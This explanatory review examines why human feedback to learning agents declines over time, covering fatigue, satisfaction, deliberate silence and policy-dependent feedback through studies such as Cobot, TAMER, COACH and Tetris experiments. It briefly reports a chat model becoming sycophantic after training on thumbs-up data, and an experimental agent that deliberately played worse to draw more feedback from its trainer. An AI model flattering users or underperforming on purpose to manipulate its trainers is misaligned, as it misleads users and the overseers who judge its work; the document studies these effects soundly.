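# Why human feedback declines: telling fatigue from satisfaction and deliberate strategy

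## Why a fall in feedback is hard to interpret

In machine learning, human feedback is any judgement a person makes of an AI system's behaviour that developers use to train or check the system. A person may press a button when a robot turns the right way, click a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, or pick the better of two replies. Anyone who gives feedback is a rater, and a rater whose judgements reach the system while it is learning is also called a trainer. The system that learns is the agent, and the rule it uses to choose actions is its policy.

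Raters often give less feedback as time goes on. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a study of people training an agent with key presses and facial expressions, found that feedback became more frequent early in training and then dropped sharply in all four conditions. The drop could have several different causes. The trainer may be tired, in which case the late judgements deserve less trust. The agent may now behave well enough that the trainer sees no reason to comment. Or the trainer may be withholding feedback on purpose, expecting the agent to infer something from its absence.

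### Optional feedback and compulsory labels

In some settings, the rater can choose not to give feedback. An opportunity is any action or answer the rater could judge, and a silence is an opportunity on which the rater gives no feedback. The feedback rate is the share of opportunities that receive feedback.

Users of chat products usually give no feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined a chat assistant for software developers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every answer. Users clicked one on about 0.6% of turns and in about 2% of conversations. On Meta's chatbot, users can press and hold a message to give it a heart, or "Love Reaction". *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages get one.

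Companies still train on these sparse signals. Han and colleagues at Meta trained a model to earn more hearts, and the rate of hearts rose by up to 28% in a live test. OpenAI added thumbs data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal in its update of 25 April 2025. It later judged that this change, together with others, may have contributed to the model's sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them.

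Anyone who trains a model on optional feedback has to decide how to treat messages that get no reaction. Han and colleagues label a message 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not, so a message that nobody reacted to counts as a negative example. In Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small language model learned each night from the reactions of simulated users, and a missing reaction counted as "null" and had no effect on training. If users tire of reacting while the answers stay as good as before, the first method gives later answers lower labels on average, while the second only leaves the model with fewer examples to learn from.

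In compulsory labelling, raters are usually paid and must answer every item in a queue, so they cannot stay silent. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues describe the most common form in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*. It is the pairwise comparison, in which the rater sees two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. The answers are used to train a reward model, a second program that learns to predict people's preferences and then scores the agent in their place.

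Here the feedback rate stays at 100% however tired the rater is, so fatigue can only show in the answers themselves. Kaufmann and colleagues mention "straightlining", where a rater keeps picking the same option regardless of the item. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for something similar in the work of three people who labelled texts in batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. One of the three showed only a weak trend. For the other two, runs of five or more became more common from the fifth batch on, which is also where agreement between the annotators fell most steeply. A stretch of similar texts would also lengthen the runs, but it is harder to see why it would make people disagree.

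Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many raters have no view and answer only because they have to. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from preference data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those raters might well have given no answer if they could have skipped the question. Some interfaces let raters reject a comparison. This can make the labels less noisy, but it also brings back missing answers, which are hard to interpret.

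### Whether people respond, and what they say when they do

Recorded feedback has two parts. Let *p* be the probability that a rater responds at a given opportunity, and let *v* be the average value of the feedback when the rater does respond. If the log stores each silence as a zero, then

average feedback per opportunity = *p* × *v*

The feedback rate is an estimate of *p*. The value *v* combines the sign of the ratings with their magnitude, or how strong they are. On a scale from −4 to +4, for example, +1 and +4 have the same sign but different magnitudes.

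Average feedback per action can fall because the trainer responds less often or because the ratings are lower. Suppose a trainer responds to 60 of 100 actions with an average rating of +3, giving an average of 1.8 per action. That average drops to 0.9 if the trainer responds to only 30 actions at the same average rating, or if the trainer still responds to 60 but the average rating falls to +1.5. The average alone therefore can't distinguish a trainer who responds less often from one who has become less enthusiastic. In compulsory labelling, the response rate *p* is fixed at 1, so any change in feedback has to appear in the ratings.

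Published figures often cover just one of the two parts. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the chatbot Claude, sampled about 42,857 rated interactions for each month from October 2024 to October 2025. The share with a thumbs-up rose from 75.7% to 83.7%, which is a change in *v*. The monthly sample has a fixed size, so it gives no information about *p*. The table would look the same even if users had clicked half as often by the end.

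A feedback rate is a fraction, so it can fall even when people give no less feedback in total. On the social network X, users write Community Notes that add context to posts, and other users rate the notes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that ratings per submitted note fell by 35% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the number of submitted notes grew to 1.59 times its earlier level, so the total number of ratings rose by about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03).

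### Three explanations and two confounders

Fatigue is a decline in attention or judgement caused by time spent on a task. Tired trainers who can choose when to give feedback may give less of it, while tired raters who have to answer are more likely to answer carelessly, which lowers reliability (the probability that a label is correct). Kaufmann and colleagues expected fatigue to matter when people label behaviour for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, but they knew of no study that had tried to measure it there. They also note that raters gain experience by repeating the task, so later labels can be better than earlier ones.

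The records that would show why feedback fell are often missing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that preference datasets usually lack time on task, breaks and workload, and don't reliably include an identifier for each rater. Without an identifier, nobody can check whether one person's labels got worse over time.

A satisfied rater stops responding to good behaviour because it seems good enough, and intends no message by stopping. The feedback rate can fall even if the rater's habits never change. Suppose a rater consistently reacts to 90% of mistakes and 30% of correct actions. When the agent gets half its actions right, the feedback rate is 60%. When the agent gets 90% right, the rate is 36%.

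A feedback strategy is a trainer's rule for when to reward, punish or stay silent, and under such a rule silence can be a deliberate signal. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work that found some trainers reward correct actions and ignore wrong ones, some mainly punish, and some hardly respond at all. A trainer can also change rules partway through. A trainer who responds to 90% of mistakes and 30% of correct actions might be satisfied, or might be following a deliberate rule. The difference is whether the trainer intends the silence to be understood, which a log of clicks doesn't record.

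*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the training algorithm COACH, cites earlier reports that trainers give less feedback as learning progresses. It names trainer fatigue and policy-dependent feedback as two possible causes. In policy-dependent feedback, trainers judge an action against the agent's current behavior, so their feedback changes as the agent improves. The paper's own experiment showed that the same action can receive praise or blame depending on what the agent did before. This is good evidence that policy-dependent feedback exists, but it does not rule out fatigue as a cause of the decline.

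Feedback can also decline when the raters haven't changed, because the items may get harder to judge. Most labelling jobs draw on a fixed dataset, but Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a learning agent produces its own items, so these change as it learns. The method for choosing items can add to the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that asks people to compare the pairs of clips on which its models disagree most. Even a rater who isn't tired can make more errors on close calls like these, and can leave more of them unanswered where that is allowed.

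The overall response rate can also change because some raters leave and others join. If ten raters respond to 80% of what they see and ten respond to 20%, all with the same number of opportunities, the pooled rate is 50%. If five of the more responsive raters leave, it falls to 40%, though no individual has changed. Departures can instead hide fatigue when the most tired raters quit first, because those who remain make the group look less tired than it was.

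*Who's in Charge?* cannot separate a change in how Claude's users behave from a change in which users give feedback. It suggests, for instance, that as models improve, fewer people may report basic failures, which would change the mix of rated conversations. Fewer such complaints would also raise the share of thumbs-up, even if users were no easier to please. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), a study of Community Notes, partly addresses this problem by separating raters who were active before 1 October 2022 from those who joined in the next three months. This prevents newcomers from causing a change among the early users, but early users who quit can still cause one.

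### Why less praise does not mean worse feedback

A decline in feedback is easy to overinterpret. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) discuss it as an effect of user fatigue. They write that people give less feedback over time and that its quality also diminishes, "as humans tend to give less positive feedback over time". They add that the decline also depends on the agent's behaviour, and that people praise the agent less once it is adopting what they taught it. These qualifications are sensible, but they undercut the claim about quality, which the survey does not revise.

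The amount of praise can fall without any fall in the quality of the feedback, if quality means how often the labels are correct. If an agent gets 80 of 100 actions right and then, after trying something new, only 60, a trainer who labels every action correctly will give a quarter fewer rewards. A trainer who judges actions against the agent's recent performance will also praise ordinary good work less as the agent improves, and that too can be careful judgement.

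Frequent praise doesn't mean the feedback is good either. A bored rater who clicks thumbs-up out of habit gives more praise than before, but worse feedback. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked. They thanked it anyway, and 80% of the lessons it took from their reactions were failures.

A drop in praise would be some evidence of lower quality if the agent's behaviour, the difficulty of the items, the group of raters and the raters' rules had all stayed the same. But training is supposed to change the agent's behaviour.

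### A running example

A small invented case makes the three explanations easier to compare. Early in training, an agent gets 50 of 100 actions right and its trainer gives 80 responses. Late in training it gets 90 of 100 right and receives 40 responses. The feedback rate has halved, from 80% to 40%. Those 40 late responses could come from any of three trainers:

| Trainer late in training | Rewards | Punishments | Silences |
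|---|---|---|---|
| Tired | 36 | 4 | 60 |
| Satisfied | 32 | 8 | 60 |
| Switched to rewards only | 40 | 0 | 60 |

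## What records of people training agents show

### Cobot

One of the earliest long records of people training an agent comes from LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where users talk, play and build things together. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes a chat agent that spent most of its time in one of the busiest public rooms. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay quiet, bring up sports or politics (in four ways), comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users to each other, or start one of two kinds of "roll call", a LambdaMOO word game in which people add their names to a statement they agree with. Users could reward or punish Cobot at any time with a typed command. Gestures they already used on each other, such as hugging and spanking, also counted as feedback, but with less weight.

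*Cobot*, the first report on the experiment, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, covers a log from 10 May to 10 October 2000. In those five months Cobot took 63,123 actions on its own initiative, and 3,171 of them (about 5%) received a reward or punishment from at least one of 254 users.

Feedback fell over the months. Isbell and colleagues plotted a running average of the reward per action, once with its sign and once without, so that in the second version a punishment counts as much as a reward. Both averages fell, for all users together and for two of the most dedicated trainers, User M and User S. The unsigned average is more useful because it would have stayed level if people had simply come to dislike Cobot and replaced their hugs with spankings, whereas the signed average would have dropped.

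Isbell and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. First, users' tastes change. Novelty matters a lot in LambdaMOO, and a feature that excites people when it arrives can later irritate them. Second, once Cobot seemed to behave as users wished, they were satisfied and felt no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. The researchers concluded that average reward, the usual metric in reinforcement learning, was a poor measure of Cobot's success.

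The evidence for satisfaction comes from Users M and S. User M gave feedback on 594 actions and mostly favoured roll calls, which the learned policy came to choose 99% of the time. User M then gave less feedback, as a satisfied trainer would. User S is a weaker case. This user gave feedback on 69 actions and preferred social commentary, which the learned policy chose 38% of the time. That is well above the 11% expected by chance, but the policy still chose other actions most of the time.

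The other users are unlikely to have stopped giving feedback because Cobot had learned to please them. For the vast majority of users, the learned policy stayed close to choosing at random, and 218 of the 254 users gave feedback on 20 actions or fewer. Some probably tried the new feature and moved on. Others may have noticed that their training changed nothing, and the researchers had expected users to lose interest quickly if they saw no effect.

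One trainer in the log, User O, may also have been bored. User O seems to have disliked roll calls most when several came in a row or when Cobot repeated the same one. Repetition lowered User O's ratings, so bored trainers do not always stop giving feedback.

### TAMER and the museum study

Most of the later records come from agents built on TAMER, a method for learning from live human ratings. A TAMER agent keeps a model, Ĥ(*s*, *a*), that predicts the rating a trainer would give to action *a* in situation *s*. When the trainer presses a key, the agent treats the rating *h* as the correct value for the action it has just performed and adjusts its model to reduce the error *h* − Ĥ(*s*, *a*). It then picks the action with the highest predicted rating. Unlike most reinforcement learning agents, it doesn't add up expected future ratings, because TAMER assumes the trainer has already considered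 an action's consequences when rating it.

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* is the largest of these studies. It analysed data from 498 of the 561 visitors, aged 6 to 72, recruited at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. Visitors trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario for up to 15 minutes, often alongside family or friends training their own agents. The researchers told some visitors that the agent would also learn from their facial expressions, but it learned only from key presses. Whenever a visitor stopped pressing keys, the agent stopped learning until the next key press.

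Feedback in this study rose before it fell, which fatigue alone would not explain. Visitors had no practice session, so they may have needed time to get used to the keys and work out what deserved a rating.

According to the study's introduction, people may tire of pressing buttons, which is part of the case for reading their faces instead. This is plausible, but fifteen minutes is a short time for someone to become exhausted, and the study has no separate measure of tiredness.

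Satisfaction doesn't neatly explain the decline in feedback either. Tests at different stages of training showed that the agents' performance rose quickly and then fell. Early on, trainers taught Mario to run to the right, which finishes the level and earns 100 points. Later, many moved on to harder lessons, such as picking up mushrooms, which earns nothing. To learn this, the agent had to unlearn some of its running, which lowered its scores. So feedback seems to have fallen while the agents' scores were getting worse. A trainer who cared about points should have had more to complain about. But a trainer who wanted mushrooms might have been quite happy with a low-scoring agent, so the score is only a rough guide to what trainers thought.

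### Two experiments with Tetris

Logs like these show that feedback falls, but not what would have happened if the trainer had seen the task differently or the agent had behaved differently. Knox, Glass and colleagues varied these things in two experiments, reported in *How humans teach agents*. In both, students at the University of Texas at Austin watched a TAMER agent play Tetris and rated where it put each piece. They had one key for praise and one for criticism, and could press up to four times to make a rating stronger.

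In the first experiment, 27 people knew they were teaching the agent, while 30 believed they were critiquing a recording. The agent was learning in both groups. The researchers predicted that the teachers would cut back sharply on feedback once the agent was playing reasonably well, but they also considered it possible that teachers would be more engaged and give more.

Neither happened. Over 720 piece placements, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback, or in how this changed over time. Because a non-significant result can mean that a study was too small, the researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. For feedback frequency, the data were 4.67 times as probable if the groups were the same as they were under a standard range of possible differences. For the performance of the trained agents, the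 factor was 4.28.

This bears on the idea that trainers use silence as a message. If trainers often went quiet to tell the agent something, the teachers should have behaved differently from the critics, because nobody can send a message to a recording. Knox and colleagues detected no difference. The experiment is less informative about satisfaction, since a critic can also watch an improving player and decide that it needs no further comment.

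The instructions may also have led people to give feedback more often. In the first experiment, the researchers told people to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, and people responded to a large share of moves. In the second, they told people to press a key "if you feel it is necessary" to reward or punish the agent. Feedback became less frequent, even among people training an almost identical agent. The two experiments used different participants, so the wording may not be the only cause, but the drop suggests that instructions can change the feedback rate before fatigue or satisfaction has any effect.

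The second experiment tested whether an agent could get more feedback by playing worse when its trainer responded less often. The agent kept two running totals, *a* for responses and *b* for opportunities to respond. At every step it cut both to a fifth of their value, added 1 to *b*, and added 1 to *a* only if the trainer had responded. The ratio *a*/*b* was its estimate of recent feedback frequency. If a trainer who has been responding to every move skips one, the estimate drops from 1 to 0.2. If the trainer skips the next move too, it drops to 0.04. The lower the estimate, the more likely the agent was to choose a move that it expected the trainer to dislike.

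There were three groups:

- **Greedy (19 people).** The agent always played the move with the highest predicted rating.
- **Reactive (30 people).** The agent played worse when its own trainer gave less feedback.
- **Yoked (30 people).** The agent played worse when a matched trainer in the reactive group gave less feedback, whatever its own trainer was doing.

The yoked group was there to separate the effect of bad moves in general from the effect of bad moves that follow the trainer's own silence.

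In the full sample of 79 people, feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the groups, but the manipulation made the agents' learned performance worse. When the researchers later tested all the agents playing their best learned moves, the greedy group's agents cleared more lines than those of the reactive group (p = 0.015) and the yoked group (p = 0.024).

An increase in feedback appears only in a second analysis, restricted to successful trainers. Many people never got their agent to play well, and a deliberately bad move doesn't stand out when an agent always plays badly. Knox and colleagues therefore kept only trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than 10 lines per game, and ignored the first two stretches of training. This left 10 people in the reactive group, 16 in the greedy group and 10 in the yoked group. The reactive group gave the most feedback, but its difference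 from the greedy group was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

Even this result needs caution, because the restriction affected the groups unequally. It kept 16 of the 19 greedy trainers but only a third of the people in each of the other groups, partly because removing one member of a matched pair meant removing the other. Successful trainers generally gave more feedback in all three groups, so stricter selection could by itself have raised the reactive group's average. The best evidence for a real effect is that the yoked group went through the same selection and still gave less feedback than the reactive group, but Knox and colleagues report no significance test for that difference.

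Successful trainers also responded to roughly four in five moves. That left little room for an agent's bad behavior to increase their feedback, so the experiment is a weak test of whether mistakes can get a trainer who has mostly stopped responding to start again.

Other descriptions of the result are stronger than the data. Agents that tied bad moves to the trainer's feedback performed worse in the full sample, but the finding that they received more frequent feedback depends on 36 people selected as successful trainers. The paper's introduction omits this restriction when it states that the method increases the overall frequency of feedback. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, by Li, Hung and colleagues, says that these agents "elicited a higher overall frequency of feedback and yet performed worse". *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* also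 cites the experiment as showing that an agent can elicit more feedback in this way.

Knox and colleagues suggest two reasons for the worse performance. Ratings of bad moves may have taught the agent to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, which is little help in finding the best. Or the bad moves may have frustrated trainers and made their ratings less accurate. The researchers propose testing this by replacing all the human ratings with ratings from one fixed rule and training the agents again. If the performance gap remained, the choice of moves would be the cause.

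### Displays and leaderboards

An agent can also try to keep its trainer involved without playing worse. Li and colleagues (2013) let 51 people train a Tetris agent online for up to seven days. For 16 people, a bar graph above the board showed how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. For 19 others, the graph showed how uncertain the agent was about its current move. The remaining 16 saw no graph.

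The uncertainty score was a weighted average of the differences between the current situation and the three most similar ones in which the agent had already received feedback. Any rating would therefore lower the uncertainty bar, whether or not the rating was a good one.

Both graphs led people to train longer and press the keys more often. The first two columns below come from the reported group averages, and the third is the second divided by the first.

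| Compared with no graph | Training steps | Key presses | Presses per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance graph | 6.65 times | 2.65 times | 0.40 times |
| Uncertainty graph | 3.74 times | 4.90 times | 1.31 times |

People who saw the performance graph gave far more feedback in total, but less than half as much per step, so whether the graph seems to have made trainers more engaged depends on which measure is used. Neither figure shows exactly how often trainers gave feedback, because a trainer could press a key several times to strengthen one rating.

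Feedback declined more slowly in both groups with a graph, partly because people in those groups stayed longer. Everyone without a graph had stopped training by about step 2,800, whereas the longest training run in the study lasted about 20,000 steps. A curve of average feedback cannot show whether a display made each person respond more readily or kept more people from leaving.

The additional feedback did not reliably produce better agents. At the end of training, agents cleared an average of about 1,242 lines per game in the performance group, 927 in the group without a graph and 645 in the uncertainty group, which gave the most feedback. Neither difference from the group without a graph was statistically significant.

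*Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) tested the suspicion that people who saw the uncertainty graph were sometimes pressing keys just to bring its bar down. The researchers took the recorded feedback of trainers who had seen no graph, added random praise or criticism to some of the moves that had received none, and trained new agents on the altered records. When they added random feedback to 25% of these moves, the agents' final performance and average uncertainty came close to those of agents whose trainers had seen the graph.

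A good match doesn't prove that people behaved this way, and after the first 400 steps, a rate of 50% matched the uncertainty scores better than 25% did, though it predicted final performance poorly. Still, the simulation shows how a display can lead people to give uninformative ratings when they would otherwise have given none. A recovery in the feedback rate is of little value if the new ratings are random.

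Li, Hung and colleagues also tried social pressure in *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents* (2014), where 85 people trained Tetris agents through Facebook. Some saw a leaderboard comparing their agent with those of their friends and other users, and some of these people also got notifications about their ranking while away from the app. Both leaderboard groups trained for longer and gave feedback on more steps than people who saw no leaderboard.

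Adding notifications raised the mean training time but lowered the median, which suggests that a few people trained for much longer while the typical person did not. Because notifications arrive during breaks, people who come back after one have had both a reminder and a rest, so we cannot tell from their return whether they had been tired.

Both published accounts report that the leaderboard helped the agents, but they differ on whether notifications did. The 2014 paper reports no further improvement in performance from notifications. *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2017), a longer article on a study with the same number of participants, reports that notifications did improve learning.

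The museum study suggests that performance displays aren't always enough to sustain feedback. Feedback fell sharply even though every visitor saw a graph of the agent's performance and some also saw a leaderboard of their own group. Visitors with the leaderboard seemed to give slightly more feedback during the first 1,000 steps, but the difference wasn't significant.

### What it means when feedback recovers

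A trainer may have been tired even if feedback comes back when the agent makes mistakes. The invented case from the previous section shows why. Late in training, the agent gets 90 of 100 actions right, and each of the three trainers responds 40 times. Suppose the agent suddenly gets worse and gets only 50 of 100 right, while each trainer keeps responding to right and wrong actions at the same rates as before.

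The tired trainer responds to 40% of both correct actions and mistakes, so still gives 40 responses per 100 actions. The satisfied trainer, who had been responding to 8 of 10 mistakes but only 32 of 90 correct actions, now gives about 58. The trainer who only gives rewards has fewer actions to reward and now gives about 22. A rise in feedback after a run of mistakes would therefore favour satisfaction over the other two explanations.

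Real people don't have fixed response rates. A trainer may get bored and stop paying attention because the agent keeps doing the same thing, and a surprising mistake can bring their attention back. This boredom still counts as fatigue if it comes from time spent on the task, even though the trainer is able to continue. If feedback resumes after the mistake, that is good evidence that the trainer wasn't exhausted, in the sense of having no capacity left. But it doesn't show that the trainer had been watching carefully and staying quiet out of satisfaction. Some of the silences recorded earlier may be mistakes that the bored trainer didn't notice.

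A new display changes what the trainer sees without making the agent any worse, so a trainer who was silent because the agent was good enough has no new reason to give feedback. If feedback resumes when only the display has changed, this suggests that the trainer had been bored or that the display gave them a new goal, such as lowering a bar on the screen or overtaking a relative on a leaderboard. The experiments by Li and colleagues are therefore better evidence that motivation affects feedback than that silent trainers are satisfied.

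Novelty probably doesn't fully explain these effects, because it should wear off. In the 2013 experiment, people with the uncertainty graph were still giving more feedback than the others after 6,000 steps. By then, though, only the most persistent trainers were left.

None of these experiments observed a recovery in the strict sense. Li and colleagues compared people who had a graph from the start of training with people who never had one, rather than switching the graph on after feedback had fallen. In the Tetris experiment by Knox and colleagues, the reactive agent responded to silence as it happened, but the published results are group averages over stretches of 80 moves. They don't show whether a trainer who had just gone quiet was more likely to respond to the bad move that followed.

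A better test would compare mistakes with harmless surprises. Once feedback has dropped, an experimenter could make the agent play an obviously bad move for some trainers and change the colours of the Tetris pieces for others. A bored trainer might respond to either, but a satisfied trainer who is still paying attention should respond mainly to the bad move.

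## Less praise as the agent improves

A trainer's standards can rise as the agent improves. Someone who gives a puppy a treat for its first sit probably won't give one for the hundredth, even though the sit is just as good. Feedback that changes with the agent's behavior in this way is called policy-dependent. With policy-independent feedback, the same action always earns the same rating because the trainer's standard is fixed. As Zhang and colleagues explain, TAMER assumes that trainers rate actions against a fixed, ideal policy.

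### The advantage function

MacGlashan and colleagues model policy-dependent feedback with the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. It combines two others:

- *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its usual policy.
- *V*(*s*) is the total it can expect if it also chooses its action in situation *s* in the usual way.

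The advantage is the difference between them:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

In words, it is how much better or worse an action is than what the agent would do on average in the same situation.

Suppose an agent can take a bad action worth 0, a mediocre action worth 6 or a good action worth 10. Suppose it already behaves perfectly everywhere else, so these values stay fixed while it learns. *V* is the average of the three values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. If it takes the bad action 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, *V* is 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.6. The mediocre action's advantage is 6 − 1.6 = +4.4.

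| Stage | How often the agent takes the bad, mediocre and good actions | *V* | Advantage of bad | Advantage of mediocre | Advantage of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.6 | −1.6 | +4.4 | +8.4 |
| Middle | 10%, 80%, 10% | 5.8 | −5.8 | +0.2 | +4.2 |
| Late | 5%, 5%, 90% | 9.3 | −9.3 | −3.3 | +0.7 |
| Finished | 0%, 0%, 100% | 10 | −10 | −4 | 0 |

The good action is worth 10 throughout, but its advantage falls from +8.4 to 0. The reason is that *V* is an average over the agent's own choices:

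*V*(*s*) = sum over all actions of π(*s*, *a*) × *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here π(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. As the probability of the good action approaches 1, the other terms in the sum approach zero, so *V* approaches the value of the good action. The advantage of that action, which is its value minus *V*, therefore approaches zero. Once the policy is optimal, no action can have a positive advantage, so a trainer who follows this rule stops giving praise.

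The mediocre action starts with a positive advantage because it beats what the agent usually does. When *V* passes 6, the action's advantage turns negative. The trainer still thinks the action is worth the same, but the agent can now do better.

MacGlashan and colleagues call the shrinking praise "diminishing returns" and the switch from reward to punishment "policy shaping". The advantage also produces what they call "differential feedback", in which a bigger improvement gets a stronger rating.

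### From weaker praise to silence

The advantage predicts the sign and strength of a rating, but not whether the trainer will respond. To explain a falling feedback rate, we need another assumption, for example that trainers don't bother to respond when the advantage is small.

An agent might improve from 50 correct actions in 100 to 90, where a correct action is worth 1 and a mistake is worth 0. At first, *V* is 0.5, so correct actions have an advantage of +0.5 and mistakes −0.5. Later, *V* is 0.9, and the advantages are +0.1 and −0.9. A trainer who ignores advantages smaller than 0.2 in either direction will respond to all 100 actions at first but only the 10 mistakes later. The feedback rate falls from 100% to 10% without any fatigue.

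In this example, criticism of each mistake gets stronger as praise disappears. There is no obvious reason why fatigue would do that.

Real trainers don't follow the advantage exactly. The advantages of all the actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one, always add up to zero. In the first row of the table, 0.8 × (−1.6) + 0.1 × 4.4 + 0.1 × 8.4 = 0. A trainer who followed the rule perfectly would therefore give as much criticism as praise at every stage, and the average signed rating could not fall, as it did for Cobot.

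### The virtual-dog experiment

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people rate the same action differently depending on what came before. Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, trained a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a "good" dog took the shortest safe route.

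After every step, participants moved a slider that ran from −50 to 50. Negative values stood for punishments such as scolding or a mild electric shock, positive values for praise and treats, and zero for "Do Nothing".

Each participant watched the dog make three trips. On the first two it was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. On the third, the dog took the same alright route in all three groups, whatever feedback it had received. The researchers compared the groups' ratings of the first step of this third trip.

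| First two trips | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The group that had seen a bad dog differed significantly from each of the other two (p < 0.01 for both), and those two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

If people had used a fixed standard, every group would have given the step about the same rating, so the dog's earlier behaviour did affect the feedback. But the result doesn't fit the advantage function very well. For a dog that had always taken the alright route, taking it again was no change, so the step's advantage was zero, yet people in that group rated it −18.3 on average. They may have been comparing the dog with the good dog, since the researchers had shown everyone examples of all three routes before training. They may also have been annoyed, because the dog's moves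 were fixed in advance and anyone who had already punished the detour twice had seen that punishment made no difference.

The researchers told participants at the start that earlier training had left their dog bad, alright or good. Some of the difference between groups may come from this label rather than from what participants worked out about the dog's policy themselves.

The experiment can't show why feedback declines over hours of training. It lasted only three trips, which left little time for fatigue to set in or for standards to shift. Participants were also asked for a rating after every step, so the experiment measured how they rated actions, not how often they would have given feedback unprompted.

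### How COACH learns from feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for trainers whose feedback changes with the agent's policy. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one part of the program, the actor, chooses actions. Another part, the critic, estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. COACH has no critic and uses the trainer's feedback instead. After each action, it changes the policy's adjustable numbers, written θ, by

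Δθ = α × *f* × ∇π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *a*)

Here *f* is the feedback and α is the learning rate, a small number that limits the size of each change. The term ∇π(*s*, *a*) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Dividing by π(*s*, *a*) compensates for the agent getting more feedback on the actions it takes more often.

Praise makes the action more likely, and criticism makes it less likely. If the trainer gives no feedback, *f* is zero, so the change is zero too. A trainer can therefore stop praising a learned behaviour without causing the agent to unlearn it, and doesn't need to announce that training is over. This update rule ignores any message the trainer's silence might carry.

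If the feedback *f* equals the advantage, the average update follows the direction that most improves the agent's expected total reward. The agent then settles on a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. A trainer would need to know the agent's policy to give exactly this feedback, but real trainers have to estimate it by watching the agent.

The rule also works under one simple kind of fatigue. If a tired trainer misses actions at random, the average update gets smaller but keeps its direction, so the agent learns the same thing more slowly. COACH does not correct for fatigue that makes the trainer press the wrong button.

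In simulations with computer-generated feedback, COACH did best when the feedback was the advantage. TAMER did badly at first, and 29% of its runs still hadn't improved after 100 attempts at the task. When the feedback followed a fixed standard instead, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. The printed update rule for the simulated TAMER adds each rating to a running total, whereas TAMER normally moves its prediction towards the latest rating, so the 29% figure may not apply to TAMER as people use it.

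### A robot that unlearned what it was praised for

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried both algorithms on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. A trainer used a game controller to give ratings of +1, +4 or −1. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours involving a ball and a cylinder, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler behaviours but tended to forget earlier lessons when it learned new ones.

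To show why, the researchers built a case in which praise made TAMER worse. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a strong rating. They then taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When the robot saw both objects together, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it then moved forward.

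TAMER had learned to predict a high rating for staying still, so a single reward was lower than it predicted. In an invented example, TAMER predicts 5 for staying still and 4 for moving forward. A reward of +1 for staying still is 4 less than predicted. If TAMER corrects half of this error, its prediction for staying still drops to 3, which is lower than its prediction for moving forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying still would have made staying still more likely.

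The trainer might have done better to give no feedback. In the museum study, the TAMER agent stopped learning whenever visitors stopped pressing keys, so silence would not have lowered its predictions, as gradually weaker praise can.

This demonstration used one robot, and one of the paper's co-authors trained it. It shows that TAMER can fail in this way, but not how often it does with ordinary trainers.

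### When COACH goes wrong

COACH has its own problem with delayed rewards. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) analyses COACH under three types of feedback. Reward feedback gives the immediate worth of an action. Policy feedback is 1 if the action matches what the trainer wants and 0 if it doesn't. Advantage feedback compares the action with the agent's current behaviour.

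Many tasks have a discount factor, γ, so that a reward *t* steps later counts for γᵗ of its full value. COACH leaves this factor out, which is equivalent to setting γ to 1.

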